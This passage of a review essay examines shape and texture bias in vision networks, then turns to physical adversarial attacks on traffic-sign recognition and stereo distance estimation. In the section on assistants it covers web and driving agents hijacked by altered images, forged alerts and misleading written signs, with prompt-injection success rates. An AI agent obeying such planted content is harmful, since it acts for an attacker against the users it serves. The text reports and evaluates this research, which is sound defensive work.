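Lu and colleagues adversarially trained three control networks, with changes of up to 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks resisted gradient-based attacks well but were less accurate under random noise than the developmentally trained DVD-B. Under severe impulse noise, for example, DVD-B was about twice as accurate. Developmental training also took 4.62 times less computing time. It therefore looks like an efficient way to improve tolerance of damaged images, but the results don't show that it can replace adversarial training as a defence against deliberate attacks.

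### A separate test of infant-like training

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea without labels in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained networks on videos of objects that went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp, and rewarded the networks for giving similar descriptions to neighbouring frames. They left out limits on contrast, which had the largest effect in Lu and colleagues' study, so their work tests the general approach rather than replicating that study.

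Order mattered here too. With the colour schedule alone, the error score on damaged images was 84.8 in the natural order, 87.3 when the stages were shuffled and 94.1 in reverse. Training in full colour throughout gave 90.8. The reversed schedule has an obvious disadvantage, because the network finishes training on greyish images and then has to classify coloured ones. The shuffled schedule doesn't have this problem, and its score was much closer to that of the natural order.

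Cai and colleagues then trained networks on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn by one young child. Infant-like images made up the first 30% of training, and ordinary images made up the rest. The table compares this with standard training for two architectures and two methods that need no labels.

| Network | Error score on damaged ImageNet photographs | Shape bias | Silhouettes named correctly |
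|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SimCLR | 77.0 → 71.5 | 20% → 29% | 41% → 41% |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 71.3 → 64.8 | 41% → 45% | 54% → 41% |
| Transformer, DINO | 70.2 → 70.3 | 19% → 19% | 51% → 62% |
| ResNet, DINO | 77.4 → 66.7 | 19% → 24% | 47% → 47% |

In each cell, the first figure is for standard training and the second for infant-like training. With infant-like training, three of the four networks did better on damaged photographs, but none of those three improved at recognising silhouettes, and one got considerably worse. The only network that improved on silhouettes did not improve on damaged photographs. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that infant-like training makes networks robust by teaching them global shape.

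The paper nevertheless describes the results as a human-like shape bias that is even stronger on silhouettes. The shape tests used only three categories, so the scores are imprecise, but a shape bias of 19% to 45% is far below 96%. The absence of contrast limits may explain why these scores are so much lower than Lu and colleagues'. None of the reported tests involved adversarial attacks.

It is also uncertain how long the effects of early training last. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes another schedule that moves from blurred to sharp images. Its networks became much worse at recognising blurred images once the training images became sharper, so the researchers kept mixing earlier levels of blur back in. Lu and colleagues' networks, by contrast, kept their high shape bias to the end of training. Tolerance of blur may need more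 continued practice than a preference for shape does.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Hemmat and colleagues, introduced IllusionBench, a set of generated images in which the parts of a scene form a larger shape. For example, the roofs and trees of a village can form the outline of a cat when seen from a distance. The version that Lu and colleagues used has 6,874 images, which show 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene, such as a forest, a museum or an ocean. Every local detail belongs to the scene, so a network has to combine distant parts of the image to find the shape.

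Each network picked one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the researchers counted how often that label matched the hidden shape and how often it matched the scene.

| Model | Names the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 15.5% |
| ViT-L | 17.1% |
| DVD-P | 16.4% |
| DVD-S | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
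| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

DVD-S clearly performed best, naming the scene in only 20% of images, compared with about 60% for most other models. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, helped little here. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high shape bias doesn't guarantee shape-based vision, which agrees with the results from visual anagrams.

Detecting the hidden shapes may not require much sensitivity to configuration. People often see this kind of shape more easily when they squint, because blur removes the roofs and leaves the pattern of light and dark that forms the cat. A network that has learned to ignore weak, fine patterns could benefit in the same way. A simple control would be to blur the test images before giving them to the ordinary ResNet-50. If its score rose to about 36%, DVD-S's advantage would come from filtering out detail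 rather than from a better way of combining parts.

The three multimodal models at the bottom of the table were also at a disadvantage because of their prompt. The paper's main text says they were explicitly prompted to spot the shape, but according to its methods section, they were told only to classify the image into one of ImageNet's categories. A model that detected both a village and a cat could reasonably have answered with something from the village. The scores therefore measure which content a model names by default, not whether it can find the shape when asked. This difference matters because of Gavrikov and colleagues' results on prompts.

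These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are also a poor guide to current systems. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a different benchmark that tests multimodal models on visual illusions and anomalies, gives some idea of the progress since then.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without the images | 39.6% |
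| GPT-5 chat | 35.2% |
| Random choice | 29.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-4o, but newer models weren't always better. The chat version of GPT-5 scored below both GPT-4o and a model that never received the images. In one of the six groups of questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% without images, while GPT-4o scored 20% with them. Models can therefore get some of the questions right by guessing the expected answer.

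The benchmark appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later in the year. It also doesn't isolate global form, because a model can fail on an illusion by misjudging a colour, or by repeating what it learned about a famous illusion instead of using the image. A fair update of the IllusionBench scores would require testing current models on the original images with two prompts, one asking for the main content and the other for any hidden shape.

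### Whether convolutional networks need replacing

Kayyam thinks that better training images can't remove texture bias from feed-forward convolutional networks, and he attributes the bias to two parts of their design. Their small receptive fields favour local detail, and pooling, which merges the outputs from neighbouring positions, discards the exact spatial relations that define an object's form. He says better data may change a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, and the texture bias returns when the images change.

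His experiment used images 28 pixels wide. Each training image showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position, so either the shape or the texture was enough to give the correct label. There were 5,000 training images. Kayyam trained four kinds of network ten times each, without any image alterations:

- an ordinary convolutional network
- a sparse convolutional network, in which fewer units are active at once
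- a vision transformer
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose first units each receive every pixel in the image

All the networks learned the task almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because they classified images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse network relied less on texture than the others, but this advantage disappeared when he repeated the experiment with textured digits and clothes.

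The MLP's result is a problem for the argument that convolution causes the preference for texture. An MLP has no small receptive fields or pooling, and Kayyam included it because any reliance on texture would have to come from the data. If the MLP also prefers texture, convolution can't be the only cause and may not be the main one.

A simpler explanation is that the textures differ over more of the image than the shapes do. A circle covers about 79% of the square that just encloses it, so the two shapes differ only in the corners, while the stripes and dots differ across the whole object. Hermann and colleagues (2023) found that networks favour features that take up more of the image even when they are slightly less reliable, and here both features were perfectly reliable. The experiment shows which cue these networks learn first when either cue is enough. It doesn't test whether better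 training could change that, because Kayyam never trained a network on images in which the texture was misleading.

Other experiments changed the training and kept the architecture the same. Training on repainted photographs and developmental training both raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 80% or more. *The Shape of Events* compared nine ways of training the same 34-layer ResNet and repeated part of the comparison with VGG-16 and ConvNeXt. These results rule out the claim that a convolutional network's design fixes its preference for texture.

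A rise in shape bias alone can't refute Kayyam. In the abstract of *Position*, he argues that evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments, and that researchers have confused sensitivity to local contours with an understanding of global shape. Training on repainted photographs hardly improved the Configural Shape Score. Malhotra and colleagues also found that a network trained this way went back to other features as soon as those features predicted the category better.

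Convolutional networks have learned things that local fragments can't explain. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, networks learned arrangements of letters and recognised those arrangements when they were made of new letters. Networks trained on faces amplify small differences in the spacing of facial features, and the networks in Doshi's study learned to join fragments into contours. In each case, the training task depended on spatial relations, whereas an ordinary ImageNet label seldom does.

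Architecture still affects how easily a network learns such relations. When a transformer was trained only on labels, changing its positional encoding greatly changed its Configural Shape Score. Kayyam also notes that transformers often tolerate shuffled patches, and takes this as a sign that they only partly solve the problem. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, however, people kept more of their accuracy after fine-grained shuffling than the vision transformer did, so tolerance of shuffling can't by itself show that a viewer ignores form.

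The proposed alternatives to ordinary networks have a mixed record. Capsule networks have proved no harder to fool, and feedback made no difference in the letter experiment. Equivariant networks have built-in rules for how their features change when an image rotates or moves, so they do not need to learn each orientation separately. But such a network could still add up evidence from small parts without comparing those parts.

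To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, someone could train a ResNet-50 and one of these alternatives on the same photographs, first with ordinary labels and then on a task that can't be solved from small patches alone, such as telling intact animals from animals with their parts rearranged and the seams disguised. If the ResNet-50 failed at the second task and the alternative succeeded, Kayyam would have good evidence for new architectures. If both succeeded, but neither used the arrangement of parts after training on ordinary labels, it would be more urgent to change the labels than the architecture.

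## What the gap means where errors can cause harm

Benchmarks such as ImageNet count every error equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier costs a model as much as missing a stop sign would. People who decide whether a model should help drive a car or read a scan have to weigh its errors by their consequences. Suppose a condition k, such as rain at night, makes up a share pₖ of the model's use. If the model makes error e at rate rₖₑ in that condition, and each such error does harm hₑ, then

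expected harm = Σₖ Σₑ pₖ × rₖₑ × hₑ

A higher shape score makes a system safer only if it lowers this total. An attacker changes the calculation by creating the worst condition on purpose, so a defence has to work even against someone who understands it. It also helps if people can anticipate the failures that remain. For example, a driver who knows that a car's camera works poorly in low sun can take over before sunset.

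### Road signs and distances

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers designed to pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified the stop sign as another sign they had chosen in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

The stickers left the outline intact, and in the United States only stop signs are octagonal, so a system that checked the outline might have resisted the attack. But outlines can't distinguish a 25 mph sign from a 45 mph sign, which differ only in the shape of a digit. Eykholt and colleagues also built the classifiers themselves, which received images already cropped to the sign.

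*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

Later tests showed that an attack's success on one system is a poor predictor of its success on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks, all meant to hide a real sign from the car, on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against one car's stop-sign function, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success in any single combination, and the researchers had to rebuild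 the attacks from their published descriptions.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still registered it a minute after it had disappeared. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

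chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of making one appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments, the results are very different:

| Success at each moment | Hides a real sign | Makes a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 84.8% | 19% | over 99.9% |

Neighbouring video frames look alike, so real attempts aren't independent and the gap is probably smaller. Still, a success rate per frame can greatly overstate or understate the danger.

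Attacks using false signs have worked well on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertisements. They drove two production cars past the posters, and on 97% of runs the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. When 121 people judged images from the attack, only 21% thought they contained a real sign of the intended kind, compared with 90% for genuine signs. A driver would therefore have trouble anticipating this failure.

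None of these studies measured how much the cars' networks relied on texture, local shape or overall form, so they don't show that reliance on local features caused the errors. Networks that relied more on outlines might be harder to fool with stickers, but an attacker making a false sign can copy a real sign's outline.

Some driving failures don't involve recognising an object at all. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Systems with two cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in both views:

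distance = focal length × camera separation / shift between the views

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an obstacle that shifts by 10 pixels between the two images is 30 metres away. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the program may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 5 pixels, and place the obstacle 60 metres away. A perfect score for object shape would not reveal this error.

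### Colour in medical images and texture in satellite images

For some images, relying on overall form would make a model worse. Burgert and colleagues repeated their cue-suppression tests on five medical and five satellite datasets, training a new ResNet-50 from scratch on each. Because the datasets have different numbers of categories, they corrected the scores for guessing:

accuracy kept = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

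For example, if the accuracy of a model with ten categories falls from 90% to 50%, the model keeps (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50% of its accuracy above the 10% expected by chance.

Removing colour greatly lowered performance on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture lowered performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but only a little on retinas and skin lesions. Smoothing substantially lowered performance on all five satellite datasets, and removing colour also lowered it. The medical and satellite networks both depended less on local shape than networks trained on everyday photographs.

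These preferences suit the subject matter. Laboratories stain tissue so that different structures take on different colours, and several colours within one mole can be a warning sign of melanoma. In satellite images, a wheat field and a car park may both be rectangles, so a model has to tell them apart by their surfaces. Training a network on recoloured or repainted images to force it to use shape would teach it to ignore this evidence. Burgert and colleagues cite Adriano Lucieri and colleagues, who warn that a bias towards shape may be counterproductive in medical imaging, where the cues are closely linked.

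Relying on colour can still be a mistake, because stains and scanners vary between hospitals and a network may learn a colour that identifies the laboratory instead of the disease. Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy depended on colour, but not whether the same colours would be reliable elsewhere. A hospital could test this by varying colours within the range that real laboratories and scanners produce, which is more informative than removing colour altogether.

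The skin-lesion network also shows why the type of error matters. It classified 79% of the images correctly, but its average accuracy across categories was only 54%. Most images in this dataset show ordinary moles, so a network can score well overall while missing many of the rarer and more dangerous lesions.

### Assistants that act on what they see

Multimodal agents are models that use images or screenshots to decide what to do, such as which button to click. Altered images can mislead them much as they mislead classifiers. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that altered single images on web pages, such as product pictures. Across 2,250 tasks, agents took the attacker's intended action 91.9% of the time on average. The attackers had full access to the agent's code and model while preparing the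 images, so the result mainly concerns openly available models. Defences adapted to the attack reduced its success only when they also made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks.

Attack success rates also depend on the stage at which researchers measure success. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested small altered areas of a web page in 600 cases. The attack succeeded in 84.5% of cases by the least demanding of three measures, but in 20.3% by the end-to-end measure. Testing only the model's output could therefore greatly overstate the danger. But a low end-to-end rate may just mean that the attack was weak. When Han and colleagues judged earlier visual attacks by the action the browser carried out, the best succeeded only 17.4% of the time on average, far below their own attack.

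Other attacks need no pixel-level disguise. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserted forged alerts and other deceptive content into 1,083 tasks involving websites, desktop programs, phones, documents and videos. On average, nine models did what the attacker wanted 55% of the time. Telling the models to treat what they saw as evidence, and removing instructions to trust urgent-looking messages, lowered this only to 51%. For websites, desktops and phones, the test checked where the model would have clicked, not whether any damage followed.

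The forged alerts work because the model can read them, and physical signs can have the same effect. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading written signs to redirect a simulated driving agent in up to 81.8% of tests and a small real robot vehicle in at least 87%. In one example, a driving agent stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but went ahead when the word appeared in different colours.

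Better perception of form is unlikely to stop a model from being misled by written signs, since letters are shapes and the model has to recognise them to be misled. An agent can't ignore written instructions either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out that agents in the physical world need genuine traffic lights and road signs to act safely. The agent has to judge who put a sign there and whether the sign has any authority, and no test of texture or shape measures that ability.

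Newer agents are much better at resisting planted instructions. The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every such evaluation it includes. These tests include text hidden in web pages, so they don't show how well the models resist images with altered pixels.

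An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have reached 78.6% within eight attempts, so some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others. A company that lets an agent read public web pages should look at the rate after many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.

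### Whether human-like errors are safer

One argument for making vision models see as people do is that people could then foresee the models' mistakes. Drivers would expect a model to struggle in fog, but not to mistake street art for a speed limit sign.

But people make mistakes too, and a person checking a model that errs in the same way will miss many of the same cases. Suppose the person is wrong at rate a and the model at rate b, and let φ be the correlation between their errors. Then both are wrong at the rate

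ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If a model and the person checking it are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4% of cases. The human check would then be much less useful, even though the accuracy of each is unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that people and models can correct each other. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that image classifiers' errors differed consistently from people's, even when the classifiers were more accurate overall. A simple method of combining people and models did better than either alone or several models together. Outside vision, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that errors in judgements about AI safety had a correlation of 0.41 between people and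 models, compared with 0.60 between two models.

The gains can be small when people and the AI make the same errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports smaller benefits from AI help on the task where their errors overlapped most. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), teams improved on the better partner by only about 3–4%, because there were few cases that just one partner could get right.

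People may also give up a correct answer when a model disagrees. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports results for 15 cases that participants judged as cancer or benign. The AI was right in 12, and its advice raised human accuracy in each. In the three where it was wrong, accuracy fell from 86% to 46%, from 74% to 32% and from 12% to 4%. Across all 15 cases, advice raised people's average accuracy from 53% to 67%, while the AI scored 80%. But the case that fell from 86% to 46% was a cancer, and missing a cancer is usually more harmful than calling a benign case cancer.

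How a system presents its advice may therefore matter as much as how it processes images. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* suggests showing the AI's answer only after the person has made an initial judgement. That would at least reveal when the person and the AI disagree, though the person could still change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Errors can also be predictable without being human-like. A model that fails whenever a hospital uses a particular scanner makes a strange mistake, but staff can plan for it once they know about it. If people supervise a system, its errors are best when those people can foresee them and wouldn't make the same ones themselves.

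### Which measurements bear on a decision to deploy

Many of the measurements in this literature were designed to explain how models process images. They can suggest what to test before deployment, but they are poor substitutes for testing a system under the conditions where it will be used.

| Measurement | What it contributes to the decision |
|---|---|
| Shape bias | Almost nothing by itself, since real objects seldom have another object's texture |
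| Configural Shape Score | Little, unless the task depends on the arrangement of parts |
| Cue suppression | Which cues to vary in realistic tests |
| Accuracy on common corruptions | Useful if the damage resembles what the camera will meet |
| Accuracy under adversarial attack | Relevant if attackers can alter images in the way tested |
| Certified accuracy against patches | A guaranteed minimum, for the stated images and patch sizes only |
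| Success of attacks on the whole system | Directly relevant if the attackers knew the defence and had enough attempts |
| Harmful errors in realistic use | Directly relevant, if the test includes rare conditions |
| Overlap with a human checker's errors | Directly relevant where a person reviews the output |

Even the directly relevant measurements have to be made under conditions that match deployment. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes a project that tested 31 million patterns against surveillance systems and found significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

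Burgert and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50, one with basic training and one with modern training. The modern version kept more than twice the share of its accuracy on finely shuffled photographs, but it was slightly less accurate on intact ones, at 93.1% compared with 95.4%. The difference is about 18 of the 800 images, and using a ResNet-50 to choose those images may have favoured the basic version. A car's camera will never record a finely shuffled street, so the gain on shuffled images would not by itself be a reason to choose the modern version for a car.
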